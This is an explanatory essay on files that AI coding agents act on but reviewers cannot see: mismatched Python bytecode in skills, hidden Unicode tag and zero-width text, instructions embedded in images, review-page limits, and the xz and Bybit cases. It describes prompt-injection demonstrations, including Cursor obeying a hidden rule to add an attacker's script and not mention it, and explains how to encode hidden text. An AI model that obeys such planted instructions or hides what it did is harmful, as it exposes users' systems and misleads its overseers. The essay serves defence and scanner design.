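# Verifying files that an AI agent will act on but human reviewers cannot read

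## What is an opaque artifact, and why do AI agents make it a problem?

An opaque artifact is a file or package whose reviewers cannot tell, from what they see, what it will make a machine do. "Artifact" here means anything given to a computer or an AI agent to read, load or run. Compiled programs are a familiar example. Hardly anyone who installs software has read its code, but this works tolerably well because people usually know who made the program and because it keeps doing the same job once installed. It works less well with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read files, run commands and take actions for a user. What an agent does next depends on what it has just read, so a picture or a paragraph of English can now change what happens on the user's machine, which previously required a program.

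### What an agent does with a file

Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, is typical. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model gathers context, acts, checks the result, and uses each result in choosing the next step. If a user types "fix the failing tests" without naming any files or commands, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, looks for the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again.

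The agent's file-reading tool opens text, PDFs and notebooks, and passes images to the model as pictures, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If that tool cannot open a file, the agent can often use its shell tool to unpack the file with a command or a small script. A file can therefore affect the outcome when the model reads it or when the computer runs it, and a single package can affect it in both ways.

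Agent skills are packages of this sort. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format, which became an open standard that December, and OpenAI's *Agent Skills* documents the same layout for its agent, Codex. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, a text file that starts with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates and images. The folder may also contain any other files, so a skill can include a compiled program.

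The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the model receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (tokens are the word fragments in which models read). When a task matches a description, the model reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the remaining files only if it needs them. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, Claude runs scripts from the shell and receives only their output, so a script that checks a form might return just "Validation passed". This saves money and context. It also means that, unless the model opens the script, it runs code it has not read, and its only information about the script's contents comes from SKILL.md.

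### Source code, bytecode and machine code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with names and comments meant for people. A processor executes machine code, which consists of numerical instructions for one family of chips. For a language like C, a compiler translates the source code into machine code before the program runs, and the developer often ships only the machine code.

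Python translates source into bytecode, a form between source and machine code that another program, the interpreter, carries out step by step. The source line `text = fix_spacing(text)` becomes a few small steps: fetch the function with that name, fetch the text, call the function on the text, and store the result. Bytecode keeps more of the original than machine code does, since names and fixed pieces of text survive in it, and a specialist with the right tools can often recover something close to the source. But in a text editor, bytecode appears mostly as unprintable characters. Opacity therefore depends on the reviewer, and a file that a reverse engineer can read in an afternoon may be opaque to everyone who has to approve it.

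The problem predates AI. *WYSINWYX* (Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues, 2005) gave it a name, short for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute". Computers execute machine code, not the source that produced it, so even a rigorous analysis of the source can miss vulnerabilities. This can happen with a compiler that nobody has tampered with. Suppose a programmer adds a line that overwrites a secret key in memory once the program has finished with it. Nothing reads that variable afterwards, so the compiler deletes the line as wasted work, which the rules of the language allow. The key then stays in memory, even though the source shows it being wiped.

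A dishonest compiler is worse, because it can add malicious code that appears in no source file. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door into the login program and its own modification into every new copy of the compiler. He could then remove the modification from the compiler's source, and the back door would persist. Thompson concluded that you cannot trust code that you did not totally create yourself. No one can follow that rule in practice, but a narrower claim has held up. Reviewers who read the source can learn what it does, but they need further evidence that the program matches it.

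### Three kinds of opacity

Compiled code is opaque because people cannot easily read the form that the machine runs. AI agents also encounter artifacts that are opaque for different reasons.

Some instructions are legible but do not appear on the reviewer's screen. People usually view a SKILL.md file as a formatted web page, which hides any comments in the file. *When Skills Lie* (2026) points out that the model receives the raw text, including the comments. The file is not compiled, so anyone who opened it in a plain text editor could read them too. If a comment contains an order and the agent wrongly obeys it, the result is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

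A container is a file that holds other files, and a reviewer may approve it without opening them. ZIP archives are containers, and so are modern Word and Excel documents, which are ZIP archives of many small XML files. A person sees the page that Word or Excel draws from those files, while a model often receives text that a separate program, called an extractor, has pulled from them. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget whose total is stored as 1,000,000 in a cell set to display thousands. Excel shows $1,000, but widely used extractors ignore the display setting and give the model 1,000,000. A manager could approve $1,000 and an agent could act on $1,000,000, although the file contains no hidden text or malicious instructions.

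A container can also carry the other kinds of opacity. In one of the tests for *The sorry state of skill distribution*, a study of skill marketplaces by the security company Trail of Bits, a skill sent the agent to a Word document that contained both its real instructions and a script. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different remedies. For example, showing reviewers the raw text helps a lot with a web page that contains comments, but it helps very little with bytecode.

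### A formatting skill, file by file

Take a skill that tidies up text. Its SKILL.md contains a few rules, such as one space between sentences and a capital letter at the start of each, and an instruction to load the script `utils.py` and use its `format_text` function. The script is short enough to read in a minute. `format_text` passes the text through three helper functions, one each for spacing, capitals and punctuation, and returns the result. The folder also contains a bytecode copy of `utils.py`, the kind of compiled file that Python routinely writes to save time on later runs. Everything in this skill is harmless, and the compiled copy matches the source.

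| File | What the reviewer sees | What the model reads | What the computer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | A formatted page of rules | The raw text, in full | Nothing directly, though the agent acts on it |
| `utils.py` | Readable source, if the reviewer opens it | Usually only the script's output | Bytecode freshly compiled from it, if Python does not use the supplied copy |
| Compiled copy of `utils.py` | A file name, or unprintable characters | Usually nothing | This bytecode, if Python accepts the copy |

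A reviewer who reads the first two files gets an accurate idea of the skill. But the code that runs may come from the third, because Python can load a compiled copy instead of the script beside it, and its checks do not establish that the copy was made from that script. The copy is harmless in this case, but the reviewer cannot know that, because a folder with an unfaithful copy would look the same. Trail of Bits built such a folder too. It contained a text-formatting skill with an innocent script and a compiled copy that also collected the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys.

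### The inspection–execution gap

An artifact's reviewed form is the version that a person or scanner inspects, and its used form is the version that the computer executes or the model reads. An inspection–execution gap exists when approving the reviewed form authorizes a used form that nobody checked.

Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *PyCache Trap*, turned this idea into a formal condition on skill scanners, the programs that inspect a skill before installation and accept or flag it. A scanner is "executable-provenance sound" for a given skill, task and computer if

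$$\mathcal{D}(V_{\text{scan}}(S)) = \text{ACCEPT} \;\Longrightarrow\; E_\rho(S,u) \in \text{Recon}(V_{\text{scan}}(S))$$

In the formatting skill, the symbols stand for the following:

- $S$ is the skill package, here the folder with its three files.
- $V_{\text{scan}}(S)$ is the part of the package that the scanner looks at. For a scanner that reads only documentation and source, this is SKILL.md and `utils.py`.
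- $\mathcal{D}$ is the scanner's decision procedure, which takes that view and returns a verdict.
- $u$ is the user's task, say "tidy this letter". The task matters because a different request might never touch the script.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the configuration of the computer: which version of Python it has, where Python looks for files, and how it decides whether a compiled copy is current.
- $E_\rho(S,u)$ is the executable that the computer actually selects for that task under that configuration.
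- $\text{Recon}(V_{\text{scan}}(S))$ is the set of executables that the scanner can derive from what it looked at. Here it contains the bytecode that anyone would get by compiling `utils.py`.

If the scanner accepts a skill, it must have been able to reconstruct whatever the computer runs from what it inspected. The gap is the set of cases where the scanner accepts a skill but could not have done this.

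The condition holds for the formatting skill if the folder contains no compiled copy, because Python then compiles `utils.py` itself and the result belongs to the set. It also holds with the faithful copy, which equals what the scanner would have got by compiling the source. With an unfaithful copy that Python accepts, the condition fails if the scanner approves the skill.

A scanner that reads only SKILL.md and `utils.py` sees identical files in the faithful package and the unfaithful one, so it will give both the same verdict, apart from some randomness if a language model does the judging. Better analysis of the source cannot change this. To avoid accepting the unfaithful package, the scanner has to either examine the compiled file as well or reject both packages.

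Soundness in this sense is a modest property. A scanner that rejects every skill is sound, and so is one that perfectly reconstructs a malicious program and then approves it, because the condition requires only that the approval be about the right program, not that it be wise. A scanner with access to the compiled file could also "derive" that file by copying it, which would technically meet the definition without anyone understanding the program. Liao and colleagues prevent this in their own checker, which compiles the inspected source afresh and requires the supplied copy to match the result.

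The formula covers only what the computer executes. For documents that a model reads, Li defines a related concept, "extraction divergence", as any difference between the content that an Office application displays by default and the text that reaches the model. An example is the budget that displays a thousand when the model receives a million. Li calls a divergence an "attack" only if it changes the answer to the user's question. That seems the right place to draw the line, since extractors differ from Word and Excel in many ways that nobody would care about.

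### What agents add to an old problem

People ran programs they had not read long before there were agents. One change is that agents also follow instructions written in prose. A misleading manual for an ordinary program may mislead its readers, but it does not change how the program runs. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) observes that SKILL.md is both the agent's instruction file and the document people consult when deciding whether to use the skill. Its sentences therefore affect what the agent does. In the formatting skill, one line of English directs the agent to `utils.py`, and an edit to that line could direct it to another file. A reviewer who checks the code but only skims the prose may miss the instruction that determines which code will run.

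Agents also decode things that nobody asked them to decode. Data hidden in a picture used to be inert unless someone had installed a program that looked for it, so a reviewer could reasonably assume that the picture would only be displayed. That assumption is no longer safe. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) gave an agent a routine setup command in a folder that held a single picture, and the agent extracted hidden data from the picture without being asked. Li notes that coding agents write their own scripts and choose their own software libraries to read office files, so a reviewer cannot be sure in advance which version of a file's contents the model will get.

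Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, and skills installed in it have the same network access as any other program on the machine. *SkillGate* (2026) concludes that third-party content steering the agent inherits the developer's privileges.

An ordinary program inherits them too, but here the content need not be a program, and a person may not look at each step. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

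How much an agent can reach varies by product. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent starts with network access off and runs locally in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Skills that run through Anthropic's programming interface rather than Claude Code have no network access. An agent can have at most the user's full permissions, and its settings determine how many of those it gets.

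Anthropic advises a thorough audit of skills from less trusted sources before use, beginning with the contents of the bundled files. A careful person can audit SKILL.md and `utils.py` by reading them, but the compiled copy of `utils.py` opens as a screen of unprintable characters.

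## How does a file that nobody has read get approved?

Suppose a team wants to share the text-formatting skill, and a developer proposes adding its folder to the team's repository, which stores a project's files and their history. On GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, this proposal is called a pull request. A colleague opens it, reads a comparison of the old and new files (a diff), and clicks Approve. The diff shows SKILL.md and `utils.py` as text, but for the compiled copy it shows only the message "Binary file not shown." A developer called dwelle quoted that message in *automatically switch to `rich diff` for applicable binaries*, a request for picture previews to open automatically. Bytecode has no such preview, so the reviewer approves the compiled copy along with the other files without seeing its contents.

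### What the review page leaves out

Large text changes can also be partly hidden from reviewers. According to GitHub's *Repository limits*, GitHub automatically loads up to 400 lines and 20 KB of the changes to any one file, and the reviewer has to request more. Past a certain size, GitHub does not show the rest. GitLab's *Diff limits administration* and Atlassian's *Limits for viewing content and diffs*, for Bitbucket, describe similar limits.

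| Service | Most it shows for one file | Most it shows for a whole change | Most files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 20,000 lines or 500 KB | 20,000 lines or 1 MB | 300 |
| GitLab (default settings) | No separate limit listed | 50,000 lines or 200 KB | 1,000 |
| Bitbucket | 2,000 changed lines or 100 KB | 8,000 changed lines | 200 |

GitLab also collapses files once a change reaches a tenth of any limit, so a change to 100 files arrives collapsed. The reviewer can expand these files, but cannot expand a change that exceeds the limit. Reviewers can still download the proposed files and read them on their own machines, but a reviewer who works only from the web page may approve lines that the page never displayed.

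Generated files, which a program writes from another file, are a third case. They tend to be long and dull. GitHub hides a file in diffs by default if the project has marked it as generated, and GitLab's *Changes in merge requests* describes the same behavior. Both services read these marks from a settings file in the repository, so the people who write the code also choose which files start out hidden. GitLab's *Provide a means to mark files as generated, vendored, docs, etc*, a proposal for the feature, argued that such files do not usually need manual review and that showing them tires reviewers.

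That is sensible if the file came from its source, but the reviewer has to trust that it did. The compiled copy of `utils.py` is one such generated file.

GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes the Approve button only as a way "to approve merging the proposed changes." The documented steps are to open the list of changed files, review the changes, write a summary comment, select Approve and submit. They don't include stating which files the reviewer opened. The approval applies to the whole proposal, including both SKILL.md and the compiled copy.

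Projects can require approvals from people with certain permissions, and they can have GitHub cancel an approval when someone changes the code afterwards. Authors can never approve their own pull requests, but owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved. A recorded approval shows that a particular account agreed to the merge, but it doesn't include a record of what the person behind the account read.

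### The xz-utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a widely used package of compression tools. The Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified the program that accepts remote logins to work with another component, which needed the XZ Utils library, liblzma. As a result, liblzma also ended up inside the login program. In early 2024, two releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor that let an attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how the backdoor got there, mostly by describing what people did.

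Lasse Collin designed the format with others in the 2000s and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The next spring, messages signed Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens appeared on the project's mailing list, complaining that patches took too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks it likely that someone invented the complainers to put pressure on Collin, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release.

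A reviewer who judged Jia Tan by past work would have had good reason to trust the next change, because most of that work was good. After the attack, Collin went through the changes one by one, and his most common verdict in the notes published by the Tukaani Project, the home of XZ Utils, is "OK". According to the Tukaani Project's *xz backdoor*, purging the malicious files from the repository would have meant dropping eight changes out of more than a year's worth.

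The harmful code entered the repository on 23 February 2024, disguised inside new test files. A decompression library has to be tested on odd and damaged files, and a note in the test folder had explained, since long before Jia Tan arrived, that many of them were made by hand and that no better source existed. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) points out that a compiled program stored openly in the repository would have looked suspicious, but the attacker seemed to be just adding a few more test inputs. Collin's notes add that the project's test script automatically picks up every file in the folder. The new files were therefore tested, but only for whether they decompressed, which does not reveal what else a file contains.

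The test files did nothing on their own. The instructions that extracted the backdoor and built it into the library were in the release package. According to the Linux news site LWN, XZ, like many similar projects, offered both an automatic snapshot of the repository and separate packages to which the maintainer had added generated build files. Jia Tan's packages included an altered copy of one such file, which normally comes unchanged from Gnulib, a shared collection of code. The file was missing from the repository, but Collin writes that leaving it out was correct, because a standard command adds it and several others when a maintainer prepares a release.

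This was a gap between inspection and execution on the scale of an operating system. Someone could have read every line of text in the public repository without finding the trigger, which was in the release package that the distributions compiled.

People did a fair amount of checking along the way. Collin had reviewed the early patches. Jia Tan had signed the release packages, and the signatures were genuine. A later section covers what a signature can prove. Early in March, testers of Red Hat's distributions noticed that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, reported errors in liblzma. Jia Tan published a fix as a distraction, then fixed the real problem the next day by replacing two of the test files. The stated reason was that the originals contained random data from Jia Tan's own machine and that a constant seed would make the new ones easier to reproduce. A conscientious reviewer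 might well have asked for that improvement, and could not have told from the review page that the explanation was false.

Andres Freund discovered the backdoor outside the review process, while running small speed tests that needed a quiet machine. He saw that the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed at once because the username was wrong. He traced the time to liblzma, then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated Postgres tests some weeks before. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. In a comment under *A backdoor in xz*, Freund (2024) wrote that he had not noticed any delay while logging in, contrary to the popular story that a slow login gave the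 attack away, and that finding the cause "really required a lot of coincidences."

At that point the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of the distributions. Later the same day, Collin Funk (2024) replied on the mailing list where Freund had posted, using one command to compare the altered build file with Gnulib's original and laying out the differences. Cox calls the differences fairly plausible at a glance. The altered file had a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a handful of obscure lines, so someone who read only that file might have let it through. Both files were public, but apparently nobody had compared them before the disclosure.

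### The Bybit theft

In the xz case, the reviewers did not see the harmful part. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 went further and changed what its reviewers saw.

Bybit kept part of its customers' ether in a "cold" wallet, one whose keys stay off the internet. Several people had to approve each transfer out of the wallet, using a web application from a company called Safe and signing on separate hardware devices. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, at least three signers saw what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. Reports put the loss at $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) described it as the largest single-day hack up to then.

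The attack began outside Bybit, when a developer at Safe downloaded what looked like a stock-investment simulator. Attackers used it to steal credentials for Safe's account at Amazon's cloud service. According to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, they worked inside that account from 5 to 17 February, keeping to the developer's office hours to avoid standing out. Safe's preliminary report, summarized in CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, found that they got past multi-factor authentication by using login tokens that were already active.

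According to investigators quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), the attackers replaced part of the web application's code at 15:29 UTC on 19 February with a version that acted only on Bybit's wallet, and it took effect at Bybit's next transaction, at 14:13 UTC on 21 February. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the attackers removed the malicious code two minutes after the theft.

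Investigators from two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, still found copies of the code in the browser caches of the signers' computers and in a public web archive. Sygnia traced the root cause to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, and Safe confirmed this. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization.

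The hardware devices should have been the safeguard, because each device signs the data it receives, regardless of what the web page displays. But a device helps only if its owner can understand what it shows. Blind signing means approving a complicated transaction that the device shows as raw data. An expert interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* says that Bybit's signers did this, approving without verifying the full details on the device. The signers reviewed the transaction on a web page and assumed that it matched the data in the device, which was the form actually used. One remedy, discussed later, is a device that displays transactions readably.

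People at Bybit approved what a program displayed, and people who use AI agents do much the same, although no agent was involved at Bybit. In both cases, the display is only as reliable as the program that produces it.

### How often people catch what they can read

Reviewers can miss a harmful change even in a file they can read, as the xz attack suggests. On 28 February 2024 Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a build file. It stopped a small test program from compiling, so the build system treated Landlock as unavailable and switched off support for it. Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The full stop was in plain text, and the repository lists Collin as the person who committed the change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed it.

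Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on agents' permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. They worked with Claude Code in a prepared environment and approved or refused its requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

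These people were no lazier than most. They had correctly approved dozens of harmless requests, and by the fiftieth, people treat a request as something to get out of the way.

I would treat the 13.6% figure with caution and would not apply it to code review. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less attentive than a developer working on a real project, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more attentive. Anthropic published the study in support of replacing these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusing a command in the middle of a task is also different from reviewing a pull request, where the reviewer has set aside time to read. But a reviewer facing an opaque file has less to go on than the testers, who could read the dangerous command.

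Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figure. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. These rates are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem, because if 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they do object when they have an opinion about what they are reviewing. But people can reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the difference between the rates doesn't purely reflect vigilance.

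Many users also give approvals in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Often the rule covered anything that starts the Python interpreter, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent to allowing any command at all. Under a rule like that, the formatting skill's script would run without a request, and so would whatever compiled copy Python loaded in place of its source. The user would have approved the file weeks before it arrived. (Auto mode sets such broad rules aside while it is on.)

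### Would more reviewers help?

An obvious reply to all this is to ask for more approvals. It has some force where reviewers can see the problem. Suppose each of $n$ reviewers notices a visible problem with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $q$ be the probability that the reviewed form shows the problem in the first place. Then the chance that at least one of them catches it is

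$$P(\text{caught}) = q\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr)$$

This example assumes that $q = 1$, so the problem is always on the page, and borrows 13.6% for $p$ as an illustration. One reviewer then catches the problem 13.6% of the time, three catch it 35.5% of the time, and ten catch it 77% of the time. Adding reviewers helps, but it takes a lot of their time, and the gain shrinks as they tire. If each reviewer's chance falls to 5%, three reviewers catch the problem only 14% of the time.

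If the problem is in a file that the review page does not show, $q$ is zero and so is the product, however many people sign. If the page shows the problem in one case out of ten, no number of reviewers can catch more than a tenth of the cases. Bybit's rule of several signers protected it against one dishonest or careless employee, but not against a false web page, because all the signers relied on the same web application.

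Even when reviewers can see everything, it is optimistic to assume that their errors are independent. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check because it reports how the testers' decisions overlapped with the classifier's. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those, but they refused 6. Presumably the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognize. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, even though a person is a quite different kind of reviewer.

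The number of reviewers can also mislead, because several accounts may belong to one person. GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull request only guarantees a second account, and the xz attacker seems to have had several. Besides the two that complained in 2022, an account named Hans Jansen contributed code that the backdoor later relied on, then asked Debian in March 2024 to adopt the newest release. Other unfamiliar addresses supported the request, which made it look as if several people wanted the update.

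The distributions added real people, but Debian and Fedora both took in the same release packages. A decision to adopt xz 5.6 was not much evidence about the altered build file unless somebody had opened the file and knew what it should contain, though an outsider might have seen each decision as a fresh endorsement. Freund and Funk did more by themselves because each brought evidence that the approvals had lacked. Freund measured the running program, and Funk fetched the original file. Some distributions drew a similar lesson that week. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository, and Haiku switched to snapshots of it, so that they built from the code people could inspect in public.

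An extra approval is useful to the extent that the reviewer could have reached a different decision for reasons unavailable to the earlier reviewers. For example, a second signer might decode the transaction with separate software on another computer, or a reviewer might unpack an archive that everyone else approved by its file name. A third approval adds little if the reviewer only opens the same page and sees that two others have already approved.

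Trail of Bits likens its own poisoned formatting skill to the xz backdoor, since in both a bundled binary differed from the source that people could read. If two more colleagues read `utils.py` carefully and approve the pull request for the harmless version of that skill, the team has more reason to trust `utils.py` but learns nothing about the compiled copy, which every reviewer saw as "Binary file not shown." A colleague could check that copy by compiling the script and comparing the result, but in this case it is easier to delete the copy and let Python generate a new one.

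## What can an AI agent read that a person does not see?

The compiled copy of `utils.py` looks unreadable, so a careful reviewer knows there is more to check. But if a SKILL.md file displays four sensible rules and the model also receives a fifth that is not displayed, the reviewer cannot tell from the screen that anything is missing.

People judge a file by what a program displays, but a model never receives that display. It receives text as character codes that software has grouped into tokens, and some of these codes are invisible on a screen. It receives pictures as image data, and a model that can read a screenshot can also read a sentence in the corner of a diagram. An agent can also run a decoder on material it could not read at first, which adds the result to its context alongside the user's request. Because of this modality mismatch, the person who approves a file and the agent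 that uses it can interpret it differently.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number, usually written in hexadecimal, such as U+0074 for the letter t. A font supplies a shape for most characters, but some have no shape of their own because they only label or join the characters around them.

The tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, are invisible in virtually every font. Unicode added them in 2001 to label the language of a passage, and they mirror ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Adding E0000 to a letter's number gives its tag counterpart, so "tidy" becomes U+E0074, U+E0069, U+E0064 and U+E0079. If someone appends those four characters to a line of SKILL.md, the line looks the same as before. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) uses this technique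 benignly, hiding text in assignment briefs to catch answers that students paste from a chatbot.

Zero-width characters, which take up no space on the line, can carry a message too. One character stands for 0 and another for 1, and eight in a row encode a letter, so the word "tidy" takes 32.

According to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, the researcher Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the tag method against ChatGPT on 11 January 2024. Whether a model acts on such text depends heavily on its tools. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid a false answer in each of 30 trivia questions and put them to five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all since replaced by newer ones. Without tools or a hint that text was hidden, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python, they gave it between 0% and 11% of the time. When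 the prompt also explained the encoding, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98% to 100%. A few lines of Python can convert the hidden text, so the model no longer has to recognize letters in unfamiliar tokens.

The highest figures come from tests in which the models were told how to decode the messages. Someone who controls only a web page usually cannot add that explanation to the prompt, but Graves notes that attackers may control tool descriptions and plugin manifests, and SKILL.md seems to belong with these. The results also varied by model and encoding. Given Python and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width messages and almost none of the tag messages, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag messages and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. A team that tests only one model with one encoding could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

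### A rule that finds them

Tag characters are much easier to detect than to read. Their one common legitimate use today is in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, each of which consists of a black flag followed by six tag characters. A program can therefore apply this rule:

$$\text{ALERT} \iff \exists\, i:\; \text{E0000}_{16} \le c_i \le \text{E007F}_{16} \;\text{ and }\; i \notin F$$

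Here $c_i$ is the number of the $i$-th character in the file, and $F$ is the set of positions within the three flags. The hidden "tidy" triggers the alert four times. The rule needs no language model and takes almost no time.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote a scanner with a looser rule. It raises a serious alert for more than 10 consecutive tag characters or more than 100 scattered ones, according to Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*. This rule ignores flag emoji, but it would also miss a hidden "tidy". A SKILL.md file rarely needs a Scottish flag, so the strict rule would cause few false alarms there.

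A filter that deletes every zero-width character would damage ordinary text, because some of these characters hold compound emoji together and Indic scripts need them for correct spelling. Graves recommends looking instead for the patterns that encodings produce. A single joiner between two emoji is normal, but 32 zero-width characters in the middle of an English sentence are suspicious.

### From rules files to skills

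Coding assistants accept "rules files", standing instructions about a project's style and structure that teams share and copy from public collections. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reports that researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in such a file. They asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. Cursor wrote a page that loaded a script from a site that an attacker would control, and did not mention the script in its reply because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The hidden characters did not show in GitHub's pull requests either. Because the rules file stays in the project, it would affect every colleague's later sessions.

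Cursor replied that its users were responsible for the risk, and kept that position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub, whose assistant Copilot was also affected, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the suggestions they accept. That is reasonable for the generated page, where a user can find the script by reading, but it doesn't help anyone review the rules file, where the instruction was invisible. Karliner's own reference list also contains invisible text, a run of tag characters that spell out a request to print emoji and add a joke about getting hacked. They may have been copied along with the title of the page it cites.

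In February 2026, Rehberger applied the method to skills by adding an invisible line to a copy of a security-advice skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a test phrase and ran the shell command in the hidden line. Rehberger had turned on automatic approval of shell commands for the demonstration, so the agent did not ask for permission first. He also notes on his blog, Embrace The Red, that the agent loads a skill's name and description at startup, so hidden text in either one reaches the model even if nobody uses the skill.

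These were demonstrations, and Rehberger's scan of two public skill collections found no hidden instructions, only emoji and a few test files for security scanners. But attackers have used invisible characters against ordinary software. The security company Aikido found GitHub commits that combined small, plausible improvements with a hidden payload at the end of a file. The payload used characters from Unicode's Private Use Area, which the rule for tag characters does not cover.

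Several products now warn about hidden text or remove it. GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on 1 May for files that contain it, cited Pillar's research, and recommended an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights the characters by default. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) had already covered characters that change the display order of text. When Rehberger repeated the skill demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. Rehberger was unsure whether Anthropic had intended this change. Anthropic's claude.ai website had no such protection for skills at about the same time.

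GitHub removes hidden characters and comments in the page markup from user input before passing it to Copilot's cloud agent. Such a filter must cover every way of hiding text. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) found that GitHub removed these comments before an issue reached Copilot, but that text inside another markup element, also invisible on the page, still got through.

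### Instructions in pictures

By contrast, anyone who opens a picture can read a sentence in it, but reviewers tend to treat pictures as illustrations, and many scanners examine only text and code. Suppose the formatting skill includes a before-and-after picture of a well-spaced paragraph, with an additional instruction for the agent in the margin. SKILL.md itself contains only a harmless instruction to consult the picture.

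Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Screening*, measured how often such packages pass review by software. They started with 100 clean skills and made a harmful version of each with a method called SkillCamo, which puts the harmful instruction in an image and rewrites SKILL.md so that the image seems to belong there. They also made variants that split the instruction between image and text, or left blanks in the text for the image to fill. After a rejection, they could revise the wording and try again for up to five rounds. They also tested SkillJect, an older attack that uses only text, for comparison.

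| Where the instruction is | Passed the six existing scanners | Passed ExecScan |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (SkillJect) | 0–100% | 0% |
| Image only | 78–100% | 8% |
| Divided between image and text | 20–97% | 17% |
| Text with blanks, missing words in the image | 33–64% | 31% |

ExecScan is the scanner that Jia and colleagues built in response. It works in two stages, both of which use a model that can read images:

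1. The model reads the documentation, code and pictures together and writes a profile of the skill. The profile covers the skill's stated purpose, its apparent behavior, and any potential for abuse, such as sending out data or deleting files.
2. The model imagines up to five tasks for which an agent might choose the skill. For each, it lists the instructions that are plain in the text or code, adds those that emerge only from pictures or from several files together, and predicts the agent's actions. It then rates the risk of those actions.

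For the formatting skill, one imagined task might be "tidy this letter". The plain instructions lead to a tidied letter, and the note in the picture adds an action that has nothing to do with spacing. Nothing actually runs, so this "simulation" is the model's reasoning about what would happen. The final decision depends on the worst case:

$$F(S) = \max_{k} r_k, \qquad \text{flag } S \text{ if } F(S) \ge \tau$$

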